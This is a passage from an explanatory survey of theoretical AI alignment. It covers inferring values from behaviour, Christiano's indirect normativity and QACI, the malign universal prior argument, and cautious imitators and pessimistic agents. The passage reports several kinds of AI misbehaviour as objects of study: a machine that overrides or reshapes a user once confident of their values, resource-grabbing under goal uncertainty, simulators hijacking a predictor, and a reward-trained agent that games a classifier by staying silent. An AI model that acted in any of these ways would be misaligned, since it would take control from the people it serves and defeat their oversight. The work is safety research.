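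One argument for the conjecture is that the intended pair must specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. The intended pair would need to specify how much of each price was an error. The indifferent and greedy pairs treat nothing as an error, so they don't need this information.

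Judgements about errors also vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that any particular pair contains information about the person judging as well as the person being judged. They add that people have long looked for a simple way to separate aims from errors without finding one.

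These arguments show that the intended pair is complicated, but the grower's behaviour is complicated too. If the brain that produces this behaviour contains something like separate aims and plans, the shortest program for the behaviour might contain them as well. The intended pair would then need few or no extra bits.

The argument may also prove too much. An empty starting state and a law that lists every event would explain all of physics, but most people don't conclude that simplicity is useless for finding the laws of nature. A defender of the conjecture can answer that physicists mainly try to predict what would happen, including in experiments that nobody performs. In Armstrong and Mindermann's set-up, the machine can already predict what the grower would do. The remaining problem is to decide which parts of the explanation count as aims, and the shortest program for a brain may not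 have a part labelled "reward".

The conjecture is plausible but unproven. The proven results are enough to show that we shouldn't simply assume that a short pair is the right one.

Changing the definition of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the degenerate pairs remain simple even if running time counts towards complexity, although for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs the planner must be able to read the reward function's code. Limiting the length of only the planner or only the reward function fails because each degenerate pair makes one of them trivial. Requiring the two to be about equally long would exclude all three pairs, but someone could get around this by using the indifferent explanation in some situations and the greedy one in the rest.

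### Assumptions about rationality

People constantly attribute wishes and mistakes to each other, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a few simple ones, combined with data, would be enough to infer human values.

Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard method of inferring rewards from behaviour, often assumes that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose each action with a probability proportional to e^v, where v is the action's value to them. This allows for random slips but not for systematic errors. If a grower mistakenly waters heavily on nine August days out of ten and lightly on the other, the method infers that heavy watering is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more to them than light watering.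 More data about the same mistake only strengthens this conclusion. Owain Evans and colleagues handled some cases by modelling particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferring them together with the person's preferences, but this works only for biases that someone has thought to include.

The theorem applies most directly to universal empathy. In the full proposal, the learner would look for the shortest description of other agents and adopt their values, but a short description could get the agents' behaviour right and their values wrong. Potapov and Rodionov avoid this problem in their theoretical model by assuming that the other agents plan as AIXI does. In their experiments, they avoid it by supplying the learning rule or treating frequent visits as a sign of desire. The learner can infer values from behaviour because of these assumptions, not because it prefers short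 descriptions.

Hibbard's agent treats a modelled person's score as that person's value, so it doesn't have to divide behaviour into a planner and a reward function, and the theorem doesn't apply in its original form. But scoring is also behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people judge their own values differently when questions come in a different order. The agent will accept these errors along with the scores unless it tries to correct them, which would require separating aims from mistakes after all.

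Kosoy argues, against Armstrong and Mindermann, that behaviour can reveal a utility function. Kosoy's measure doesn't simply choose the shortest pair, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. The measure gives a score of about 0 to a constant reward function, since every policy does equally well on it, and to a function that rewards copying the grower. It also rejects the goal of dead plants. But it does this by assuming that people are good at getting what they want. That is a normative assumption too, and the August example shows where it can fail.

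### Evidence other than behaviour

The theorem concerns a machine that knows only what a person would do. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that knowing how the person decides might help, and illustrate this with a poker game. Alice has a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but her opponent Bob has been playing as though he holds that pair. Alice calls his bet, and either of two opposite goals could explain why. She might want the money, and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will.

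If we could see that she estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called when it was above one half, we would conclude that she wanted money. If she estimated it from Bob's manner and called when it was below one half, we would conclude that she wanted to please him. But we would have to know which part of her brain represented her chance of winning, which is the ontology identification problem again, applied to a brain instead of a computer program.

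In 2026 Friedl and colleagues proved a similar limit on evaluating AI systems only by their behaviour. A theorem specifying how much internal evidence is enough to infer human values would be useful.

Richens and colleagues' 2025 theorem about world models is more encouraging, because it suggests that behaviour should reveal something about what a person expects to happen. That could help to identify a false belief about watering in August. But the theorem concerns agents whose goals are known, and here the machine has to find out the grower's goals.

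### Settling for a partial answer

A machine may not need to know the exact reward function. Some differences between reward functions don't matter, since adding a constant to every reward or doubling them all leaves the same actions best. A weak assumption about the person's competence can also rule out many candidate reward functions without selecting one.

Suppose every outcome has a value between 0 and 1, and we assume only that the grower's policy comes within 0.1 of the best possible result. This rules out killing the plants as the goal, because the grower could easily do much better at it. Heavy crops and sweet fruit might both remain possible goals. A machine that copied the grower would lose at most 0.1 under any remaining goal. It could also safely make changes that help under all of them, such as repairing a leaking pipe, but it couldn't safely cut back the watering until it knew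 whether the grower preferred sweetness to size.

Kosoy conjectured that the utility function inferred from a very capable agent's policy would be essentially unique, but conceded in the discussion of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that this was false as stated. If we take an action that the agent never chooses and set the utility of everything that would follow it to 0, the agent's policy remains optimal, so we can't determine from the policy which utility function is correct. Another reader gave a second counterexample, in which two quite different utility functions make the same simple policy optimal.

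These gaps may matter little for predicting the agent, but they matter more when a machine acts on the utility function, because it may be able to bring about situations that the person always avoided or could never have reached. For example, we can infer little from the grower's behaviour in an ordinary greenhouse about whether they would want a plant that never dies.

Even a correct and complete account of a person's values could give a machine a reason to override that person. Suppose the machine has correctly inferred that the grower wants living plants, and that the grower's mistakes reduce the result from 1 to 0.8. It can then gain 0.2 by taking over the grower's decisions or by changing how the grower thinks. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a machine that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control from them, and that their framework cannot yet represent self-determination.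 PreDCA has the same problem, because once the machine is confident that it knows the user's utility function, it will defer to the user only as far as that function requires.

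## Can a person's considered judgement be defined through the universal prior?

A machine that infers a grower's values from behaviour has to separate the grower's aims from the grower's mistakes. Another approach is to make the machine's goal whatever the grower would decide after long reflection, which would presumably correct many of those mistakes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* contrasts it with specifying an AI system's values directly.

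*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) turned the idea of a person's considered judgement into a mathematical definition. It uses the universal prior to model the person who reflects, so any fault in the prior could become a fault in the goal.

### From recordings to a goal

The definition starts with recordings of one person, such as brain scans. Many programs could have produced these recordings. A program that stores the recordings gets longer as they accumulate, while a program that works like the person's brain stays the same length. With enough data, the universal prior should therefore favour the brain-like program. That program also gives the person's responses to inputs they never received.

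The definition then places this model in an imaginary setting with a computer of unlimited power. The modelled grower can use the computer to build a pleasant place to live, create colleagues by copying themselves or simulating other people, and study for centuries. The result they enter when they finish determines the machine's utility.

In the discussion thread *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, Christiano, who evidently wrote several of the replies, says the result is probably just a number that the machine tries to control, though people usually describe it as a utility function. For example, the modelled grower could simulate the real world, including the machine, and enter a score for what happens there. If they would enter 0.9 when the simulated machine waters sparingly and 0.4 when it waters generously, the real machine has a reason to water sparingly.

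### Why nobody has to compute it

No program can compute this goal, because no program can compute the universal prior. The modelled grower may also use more computing power than the universe contains. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the definition to "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)", which is a definite number even though nobody will ever count those primes. Mathematicians still know a lot about it, for instance that roughly one in 10^30 of the numbers in that range is prime. Similarly, a machine could form reasonable beliefs about what the grower would conclude without running the simulation. It could be fairly sure that the grower would not approve of torture, and act on that from the start.

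One participant in the thread objected that the machine may not be able to get such beliefs from the definition. Suppose the designers replace the brain recordings with a cryptographic hash, a short code that is easy to compute from the recordings but practically impossible to reverse. The definition would then search all possible recordings for the one that matches the code, so it would still pick out the same person and therefore the same goal. But a machine that can't reverse the code can't work out from the formula alone that the person dislikes torture.

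Christiano hoped the machine would realise what the definition refers to, then learn about it by watching people or asking them. He called this the sketchy part of the plan. The machine would have to draw conclusions about a mathematical object from what it sees in the world, and he wasn't sure that existing theories of rational choice allow for this.

There is also a practical danger that a machine very uncertain about its goal might decide to gather resources first, and use up the world to calculate what the grower would have wanted done with it. Some participants thought the machine would realise early that it should take control without destroying anything. Others pointed out that nothing guides it morally until it has learned something about what the grower would have wanted.

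### Would the reflection go well?

Another doubt raised in the thread is that the modelled person, shut in a box for decades to answer a moral question, might become resentful or mentally ill and give a wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the person would have unlimited computing power and could make their surroundings very pleasant. But they might instead create attractive company and never return to the question. They would also soon realise that they were hypothetical, which Christiano admitted might change their views about how much hypothetical people matter.

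*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* adds that the designers have to decide whose brain to model, at what point in that person's life, in what surroundings and for how long, and that each choice could change the outcome. Hunger makes people less charitable and less clear-headed, so a designer might leave it out of the model. But the ability to go hungry may be part of what makes people care about others who are hungry. The essay concludes that implementing the definition involves ethical decisions that look like technical ones.

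*Extrapolating Values Without Outsourcing* makes a related complaint, that Christiano formalised a way to hand the problem to simulated people without describing how values improve. That is true, but the omission was intended, since we would need the simulated people much less if we knew how to describe good reflection.

Christiano claimed that the definition was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that "does not obviously lead to terrible consequences" when a machine pursues it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

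Christiano and colleagues' 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge presents a more realistic version of the idea, without the brain recordings or the unlimited computer. A person in safe, ordinary surroundings looks only a short step ahead and chooses which of their possible future selves they would most trust to continue the reflection. That future self makes the next choice, and after many such steps the final self judges the outcome. The predictions about these people come from the AI system's own model of the world, through an honest reporter if researchers can build one. People therefore never have to judge a future they can't understand, and nobody has to predict how a brain would behave in surroundings no person has lived in. But the new version depends on solving the problem of honest reporting, which the 2012 definition tried to avoid by using the universal prior.

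### A question, a day and an answer

Tamsin Leake's proposal, QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval), keeps the universal prior but uses a real day in a real person's life. The machine first generates a large file of random bits, called the question, and sends it to the grower's computer. The grower reads the file, thinks for a day and sends back an answer file. The machine does nothing else until the answer arrives. Its goal depends on what the grower would have answered if the question file had contained something else, such as a request for a good way to score the machine's possible actions.

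A day is short, so the grower can write down their progress and ask for the notes to be used as the next question. A chain of a hundred questions gives a hundred days of thought, although the person in each link starts from the same morning and experiences only one day. This avoids prolonged isolation, but the notes have to contain everything worth remembering. Like PreDCA, QACI uses the person as they were before the machine began to act, but it doesn't try to infer a utility function from what they do.

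It is difficult to specify mathematically which person and which files the goal refers to. In *Formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, Leake and Persson start from all computable universes, give more weight to the simpler ones, and look for the question file inside them. A file is an exact string of bits, so it is easier to find than a tomato plant, which has no agreed definition in terms of physics.

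To find the file, the proposal uses pairs of programs. The first program splits a state of the world into the file and everything else. The second puts them back together, and can insert a different file of the same length. Running the altered world forward produces the altered answer. Shorter and faster pairs get more weight, as do pairs whose altered worlds share more of their past with the original. Suppose the question file is a million random bits long. A program that contained a copy of the file would need about a million bits, but one that reads the file from a laptop's memory could be far shorter.

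Most pairs of programs will return nonsense. An earlier version, *A rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, expresses the hope that the right way of reading the question will also find the answer often enough to stand out from the noise. The later version adds a signature to the answer, a long string that people can compute but that should take too much computation for the machine or the reading programs, presumably so that they can't forge it. It also gives the machine two very large files, one made before the question and the other after it, which might contain the machine's own code, an explanation of the plan and a copy of Wikipedia. Only universes that contain all these files in the right order count.

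The result is a score for each action in a finite list, and the machine guesses which action scores highest. Leake and Persson believe their mathematics fills in most of the critical details, but it leaves some functions unspecified, and they don't prove that it finds the right person.

### Universes inside the prior

Both definitions assume that the programs with the most weight describe the intended person. Christiano himself argued in 2016 that they might not. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) gives the standard account of his argument.

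Xu begins with a joke programming language in which the programmer must type every letter ten times, which makes most programs very tedious to write. But one command runs text as ordinary Python, so the shortest way to write almost any program is to use that command and write the rest in plain Python. A short program can therefore produce its result indirectly, and it then has whatever properties the indirect route has.

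Universal induction doesn't penalise running time, so its hypotheses include programs that simulate entire universes for billions of years. Some universes with very short laws may produce intelligent life. Suppose the inhabitants of one discover that their physics is simple, and infer that somewhere a universal predictor may be giving weight to a program that simulates them. That program reads its predictions from some part of their universe, so the inhabitants could determine what it predicts by controlling that part.

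They could then simulate our world and write out exactly what our sensors will record, so that the predictor gives their output more weight. At an important moment they could write something else. If a machine uses Christiano's definition, they might reproduce the grower's brain recordings perfectly and then have the "grower" choose a utility function that suits them. "Malign" here means only that such programs have enough weight to change the predictions.

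A program that predicts honestly and then cheats need not be longer than one that is always honest. An explicit instruction to cheat would add length, but here the program contains only the laws of a universe, its starting conditions and a place to read from. The plan to cheat develops inside the simulation, as human plans developed in our universe, and adds nothing to the program's length.

### The accounting in bits

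Whether the plan works depends on which program is shorter. Suppose we use a universal predictor to forecast the images from one camera. The figures here are invented.

| What the program must specify | Intended hypothesis | Simulators' hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics and starting conditions | 300 bits | 250 bits |
| Where to read the output | 400 bits | 60 bits |
| Which of the simulators' messages to read | none | 200 bits |
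| Total | 700 bits | 510 bits |

The intended program describes our universe and then specifies the camera's location. The laws of physics don't single out one camera on one planet, so its address is long. The simulators can look for a place in their own universe with a short address and write there. They don't know which predictor will read their output, so they write many messages, each for a different predictor, and the program that simulates their universe needs 200 bits to pick the right one.

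In this example, the simulators' program needs 260 bits to find the data, and the intended program needs 400. The intended program needs more because most addresses in our universe lead to places where nobody is predicting anything, such as the inside of a star. The simulators leave those places out and write messages only for predictors whose users are making important decisions. Writers on this subject call the resulting reduction in bits the anthropic update. As long as both programs fit the data, the simulators' program has 2^190 times the weight of the intended one. If picking out the message took 400 bits instead of 200, the simulators' program would total 710 bits, and the intended program would have about a thousand times as much weight.

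Xu roughly estimates that between one in a million and one in a billion predictors might have a reference machine that makes the simulators' universe simple, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important enough to influence. The simulators would save 30 to 40 bits by considering only cases that meet both conditions.

The universe Xu uses is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The rules take only about 6 bytes in some programming languages. Xu guesses that an eight-by-eight block of starting cells, or 8 more bytes, could be enough to produce intelligent life, and allows 2 bytes for reading the output. To be safe, he estimates that describing a universe with intelligent inhabitants takes between 10 and 1,000 bytes. The observations behind any important decision would contain at least a megabyte of information,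 so a thousand bytes would hardly matter.

The comparison with a megabyte is less persuasive than it looks, because both programs have to account for the same observations, so the size of the record doesn't favour either. Xu does say that the simulators' universe only has to be simple compared with other programs that predict equally well, and nobody has measured the length of those programs.

Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, quotes a version of the argument by the commenter Wei Dai in which two universes have the same laws but different starting conditions. In one, a civilisation runs a trillion copies of the other. Dai concludes that the copies together far outweigh the original. Wyeth denies that running a trillion simulations multiplies the weight by a trillion. If a program has to specify one of the trillion copies, it needs about 40 extra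 bits to do so, which cancels the advantage of having so many.

Wyeth had rejected the malign prior argument because the simulators also need to specify our planet. He changed his mind after realising that universal induction has no built-in assumption that it runs on a computer. People take for granted that whoever is making predictions is a thinker somewhere thinking is possible. The universal prior doesn't favour data from a robot's camera over data from a cloud of dust, so a hypothesis that explains why the data come from a decision-maker has an advantage. This happens because universal induction treats the predictor as separate from its world, a fault that naturalized induction is meant to correct.

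### The same danger in ordinary prediction

The argument does not require a definition of values. Suppose a laboratory uses a universal predictor to predict what program an expert would write next, and then runs the predicted program. With the figures in the table, the predictor assigns a probability close to 1 to the expert writing whatever the simulators choose.

The bound on total error limits how often this can happen. When the real expert writes something else, the predictor loses about 190 bits and rules out the simulators' program. The intended hypothesis is 700 bits long, so the predictor can't lose more than 700 bits in total, even if other simulators try the same thing. But the bound doesn't limit the harm from one mistake. If the laboratory has already run the program, it may learn what the expert would really have written too late to prevent the harm.

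Commenters on Wyeth's essay disagreed about this. One trusted the error bounds, and noted that a computable version, which mixes only programs up to a certain length and running time, has similar bounds. Another replied that agents hidden in the prior would also predict very well on average, and could choose when to make their few false predictions. He said he might pay $400 for a convincing explanation of why the bounds rule such agents out. On the narrow mathematical question, the second commenter seems to be right, because the bounds do not restrict when the errors occur.

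Wyeth's own argument from learning, which is slightly different, is that the simulators would save their interventions for important moments that are simple to specify, and that such moments become rarer over time. A predictor that passed through enough of these moments without interference would infer that it wasn't in that kind of simulation, though this could take many years.

The bound protects a definition like Christiano's even less. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers a predictor that forecasts what a person in a sealed room will say after thinking for a year. The person actually does think for a year, and the predictor then receives the answer, so it can learn from its mistakes. In Christiano's definition, the long reflection never takes place, so no observation can rule out a program that matches the recordings and then serves someone else's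 purposes.

Xu reports that Christiano has considered using the universal prior to define a utility function as a last resort. That function would control the whole future, so simulators would have the strongest possible reason to influence it. It would probably express the values of some simulated universe, perhaps with a small share for human values if the simulators had reason to bargain.

QACI faces a similar attack. Simulators could copy the question file and the observation files, then supply their own answers. Leake and Persson try to prevent this by giving less weight to later states of a universe, so that a state a thousand times further from the start counts about a millionth as much. For each pair of reading programs, they also use only the states with the most weight. They considered tying the definition more closely to the machine's own code or actions, but were unsure that this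 would help. These measures make some attacks harder, but they do not establish that the real grower outweighs all the impostors.

### Could the simulators do it?

The simulators live in a computable universe, so they can't compute the universal prior. To influence it, they need a fairly good idea of what a universal predictor elsewhere will conclude, including how much weight it gives to other simulators trying to work out the same thing. In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist says the argument depends on a gap between the computing power required to use the prior and the power required to understand it well enough to control it. He thinks such a gap would be very interesting if it existed.

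A reply in the same discussion points out that such gaps are common, because a problem usually has both slow and fast solutions. The prime number example supports this, since mathematicians can estimate the number of primes without counting them. But it doesn't show that anyone could predict a universal predictor's conclusions precisely enough to corrupt a particular decision. Xu adds that the effort might be worthwhile because a single study of the prior would give the simulators influence over many universes, although it would take computing power they could have used for things they value in their own universe.

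A second doubt is whether the simulators could discover where the program reads its output. In *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like?*, Michael Cohen argues that they have no way to do so. If their universe runs on a simple machine with 80 possible situations, and in each it might output a 0, a 1 or nothing, there are 3^80 possible combinations. These choices don't affect anything inside the universe, so the inhabitants can't learn them by observation, and intelligence doesn't help them guess between possibilities that all look the same from inside.

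Christiano answers that the simulators don't need to know the exact rule. They can write the same message in many ways at once, with star-sized clumps of matter, unusually energetic particles or a quadrillion cameras, and ignore rules that nobody could influence. The intended hypothesis needs a reading rule too, and a rule that picks out one particular camera on Earth is very peculiar. He thinks far more of the simple rules would read a deliberate beacon than an ordinary camera. This is the right comparison, since only the relative weights matter, but he supports his claim with examples, not a calculation.

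The simulators' motive is also unclear. They would have to care a good deal about events in universes they can never visit, and Wyeth suspects that this would be a philosophical mistake. Christiano replies that very little interest would be enough. If a civilisation makes the attempt with a probability of 1%, this lowers the weight of the corresponding hypothesis by only about 7 bits. Cohen objects that sensible agents don't choose their aims by lottery. Offered a certain reward of 0.9 or an even chance of 0 or 1, they take the 0.9 rather than toss a coin to decide whether to expect the 0 or the 1. Each appeal to chance may take away only a few bits, but Cohen thinks that together they account for most of what the simulators' intelligence was supposed to explain.

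Xu thinks rival simulators are unlikely to cancel out each other's influence, because a program's weight falls so quickly with its length that the simplest civilisation interested in a decision may outweigh all the others. Even a hundred equally matched civilisations could agree that each would intervene in a randomly chosen 1% of cases.

### Where the debate stands

Nobody has proved whether the universal prior is malign. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* lists essays on the question from 2018 to 2025, including one by Charlie Steiner titled "The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal." Wyeth now thinks the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but he guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice. For the argument to hold, the simulators' universe has to be simple, produce life fairly early and have a great deal of computing power, its inhabitants have to want to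 influence the prior's predictions, and our own universe has to be computable. Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, holds that universal induction isn't essential to the argument and that a more general version is easier to understand.

Kosoy also thinks the danger extends beyond universal induction. In a review of Xu's essay, she says she expects it to affect any agent that prefers simple explanations, uses hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations, and is intelligent enough to work out what kinds of civilisation simple universes tend to produce. She recommends using hypotheses like those of infra-Bayesian physicalism instead. A commenter objects that people aren't like this. He says no argument about simulators would persuade him to stab his family, because his values are tied to the people in front of him.

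Xu discusses two less demanding remedies. One is to penalise programs for running time, which should lower the weight of a hypothesis that has to simulate a universe until its inhabitants understand physics and then simulate other universes. But such a hypothesis might still be favoured if life develops very quickly in its universe. The other is to choose the reference machine using very precise historical data, so that simulators would need a great deal of computation to simulate our history and learn which version of the prior to target. Both should make an attack harder, but neither is proven to work.

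Christiano has applied roughly the same argument to the implicit prior of neural networks, which he thinks could also lead them to generalise catastrophically. The computing-power objection is more serious here, because a network of limited size could not simulate a universe in which life evolves. The danger would have to come from an agent small enough to fit inside the network and efficient enough to predict well there.

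## Can a universal learner act acceptably without identifying anyone's values?

A machine that infers someone's values has to separate the person's aims from their mistakes, and one that defines those values through the person's considered judgement has to find the right person among the programs in its prior. Some researchers have the more modest goal of building a machine that does what a trusted person would do, or at least avoids actions whose results it can't predict, without specifying the person's values.

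A universal learner can learn a person's actions more easily than their values because it can observe the actions. The grower's repeated requests for sweet fruit never changed the relative weights of the utility functions Crop and Sweetness. But when the grower opens a window, every model that predicted this gains weight. A limit on total prediction error does not guarantee that the learner will act acceptably, because one mistake at the wrong moment could kill the plants.

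### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that learns while it acts in an environment that never resets. Earlier theory assumed that the environment resets after each attempt. The imitator can hand any decision back to the demonstrator, the person it copies.

Each of the imitator's hypotheses is a policy that the demonstrator might be following. The hypotheses could be all the programs that run within some time limit, with more weight on the shorter ones. The imitator updates the weights only when the demonstrator chooses the action, since the imitator's own choices are not evidence about the demonstrator.

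Before each action, the imitator ranks the models by weight. It keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number the designer picks. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

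Suppose there are three models of a grower who decides each morning whether to water, wait or spray pesticide.

| Model | Weight | Water | Wait | Spray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Lowest of the three | | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |

With α = 0.05, the imitator keeps all three models. It waters with probability 0.1, waits with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.6. If it asks and the grower waters, the weights become 0.72, 0.26 and 0.02, so C drops out. The lowest probabilities are now 0.5 for watering and 0.3 for waiting, so the imitator asks with probability 0.2.

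An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the models, so on the first morning it would spray with probability 0.3 × 0.1, or 3%, even if A is correct and the grower never sprays. The cautious imitator can't spray as long as it keeps A.

### Bounds on requests and on rare events

The imitator is guaranteed to behave like the demonstrator only while the correct model is among those it keeps. If that model starts with weight w, the probability that the imitator always keeps it is at least 1 − α/w. In the example, this lower bound is about 92% if A is correct and 50% if C is. The designer should therefore choose an α far below w, but usually doesn't know w.

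The first bound limits requests for help, and it holds even if the imitator drops the correct model. If θ_t is the probability of asking at step t, and there are n possible actions, then

Σ_t E[θ_t³] ≤ n × α^(−3) × (24/w + 12).

Requests therefore become rarer, though they may never stop. For example, if an imitator asked with probability 1/√t at step t, the cubes of those probabilities would have a finite sum, but it would still make about 2,000 requests in its first million steps.

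The second bound concerns events that the demonstrator would rarely or never cause. If the demonstrator would never cause an event, the imitator won't either, as long as it keeps the correct model. If the demonstrator would cause the event within t steps with a very small probability p, the imitator will cause it with probability at most roughly S × t² / (ln 1/p)³, where S is the right-hand side of the first bound. This limit falls very slowly as p shrinks. The result also requires that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts to whether the demonstrator or the imitator made a choice. A grower who becomes careless because the machine usually decides would violate this condition.

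Cohen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three demanding clients. Each recommendation specifies four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and a client leaves if the recommendations clearly don't fit that client's tastes. With 531,441 possible models of the travel agent and α = 10^(−14), the imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which required a recommendation. No client left in any of 20 runs. The theorem's upper bound on the sum of cubed probabilities is about 2 × 10^50 in this example, which greatly overstates the need for help.

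With a suitable α, the ceiling grows as 1/w⁴, so each extra bit in the demonstrator's description multiplies it by 16. The researchers call this a weakness. They suggest letting the demonstrator make every choice at first, which should usually raise the correct model's weight before the imitator takes over.

The imitator also has some protection against malign programs in the prior, which predict correctly and then deviate. As long as the imitator keeps the correct model, such a program can make it ask for help but can't make it more likely to take any action than the demonstrator would be. But in the earlier camera example, the simulators' program had 2^190 times the weight of the intended one. To keep the intended model in that case, the imitator would need an α below about 2^(−190), and the upper bound on its requests for help would be astronomically high.

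### A planner that assumes the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that seeks reward but plans cautiously. The agent selects environment models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until they cover a fraction β of the posterior, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those models.

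In the lever example, the left lever always gives 1/2, while the right one gives 1 in Rich and breaks the machine in Trap. Suppose Rich has a probability of 99%. With many cycles left, AIXI would pull the right lever. An agent with β = 0.995 has to consider Trap as well, so it values the right lever at 0 and pulls the left one.

Without help, the agent would pull left forever, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor. At each step, the agent draws an environment model and a model of the mentor from its posteriors, and calculates how much reward that mentor would get in that environment. If this exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever the agent's worst-case value is 0. If the mentor pulls the right lever and the machine survives, the agent can rule out Trap.

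Their main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as the agent taking over the grower's keyboard. The agent's hypotheses include the true environment and an altered version that is identical until E happens but gives no reward afterwards. Both have made the same predictions so far, so their relative weights haven't changed. If the agent is pessimistic enough to consider the altered version, causing E has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent does something else or calls the mentor. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior used a similar threat of zero reward to keep AIXI following an arbitrary policy, but here the mentor can show that a threat is false.

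Nobody has to describe E to the agent or even be able to recognise it, but more complicated events require more pessimism. If the true model has half the posterior weight, β must be above about 0.9995 when E takes 10 extra bits to describe, and above about 0.9999995 when it takes 20.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of asking goes to zero. It can also outperform a mentor who tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and another worth 1/2, because it learns to favour the first. But the theorem doesn't limit how long this takes, and a larger β leaves more models for the agent to rule out before it can use an opportunity. The agent avoids harmless novelties along with harmful ones, so it might never be the first to try a new fertiliser.

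Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, obtain a rate of learning with a simpler design. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows rewards as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has much more to lose than to gain from anything new. With L = 1,000, a plan with a 1% chance of permanent disaster is worth about −9, even if it is otherwise perfect. A mentor takes over if the agent's best plan is worth −1 or less, and also at random times to explore.

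Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows at most slightly faster than T^(2/3), where T is the total number of steps. They also prove that the agent's own planning is not the first to trigger any sufficiently simple event. These guarantees require a lot of the mentors' time. Under the theorem's schedule, if each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous one's, random takeovers by mentors still fill nearly a fifth of the agent's time after a million steps, and about 3% after a billion.

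### Why staying close to an imitator can fail

Developers of language models have commonly used a different compromise, training a model to earn reward but penalising it for moving too far from a base model that predicts human text. They usually measure the distance by KL divergence, which is the expected extra log loss from using the base model to predict the new model's actions. If the base model gives an action a probability of 1/1,024, a new model that always takes that action has a KL divergence of 10 bits.

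*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this penalty is unreliable when the base model is a Bayesian imitator. Suppose the grower never sprays, but the imitator sprays on 3% of mornings. The imitator still predicts the grower with a log loss of less than 0.05 bits each morning. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, even though the agent's divergence from the grower is infinite.

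The problem is worse in unfamiliar situations. For every model of the grower, the universal prior contains a variant that behaves identically until some simple event first happens, and then maximises reward. Suppose the switch adds 20 bits to the model's length. The variants predict as well as the originals until the event, so earlier data can't reduce their probability relative to the originals. When the event happens, the imitator therefore gives the reward-maximising policy a probability of about one in a million. Sampling actions from the imitator would almost never produce that policy, but an agent with a lifetime budget of 20 bits can adopt it with certainty, even if the grower would never behave that way.

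More training data removes only the simplest of these opportunities. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They also show that constraining the agent by total variation distance, another common measure, works even worse, because the agent would make only reward-maximising actions more likely, even if the imitator were perfect.

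The researchers tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. The agent received more reward when a small classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. The researchers limited its total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.)

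With a budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored each empty reply as neutral, at 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence, so continuing added very little divergence. With 10 nats, the agent moved partway towards the same behaviour. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's teaching better in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agents and 89% with the 20-nat agents. The effect was no weaker in longer conversations, although the budget had to cover more text. The researchers therefore advise developers to consider total divergence rather than the average per token.

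If an agent can diverge from the base model by 10 nats, it can always do something that the base model would do once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, because silence is a simple behaviour for reasons unrelated to reward, and Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian. But it shows that training for reward can push a predictor into a simple pattern with a mostly one-off increase in divergence.

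In theory, the cautious imitator from 2021 solves this problem. As long as it keeps the correct model, it never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. An agent within some divergence of this imitator is therefore within the same divergence of the demonstrator. If the imitator allows no suitable action, the agent asks for help. How to build a practical version is an open question. Several separately trained models might stand in for the leading hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every relevant possibility.

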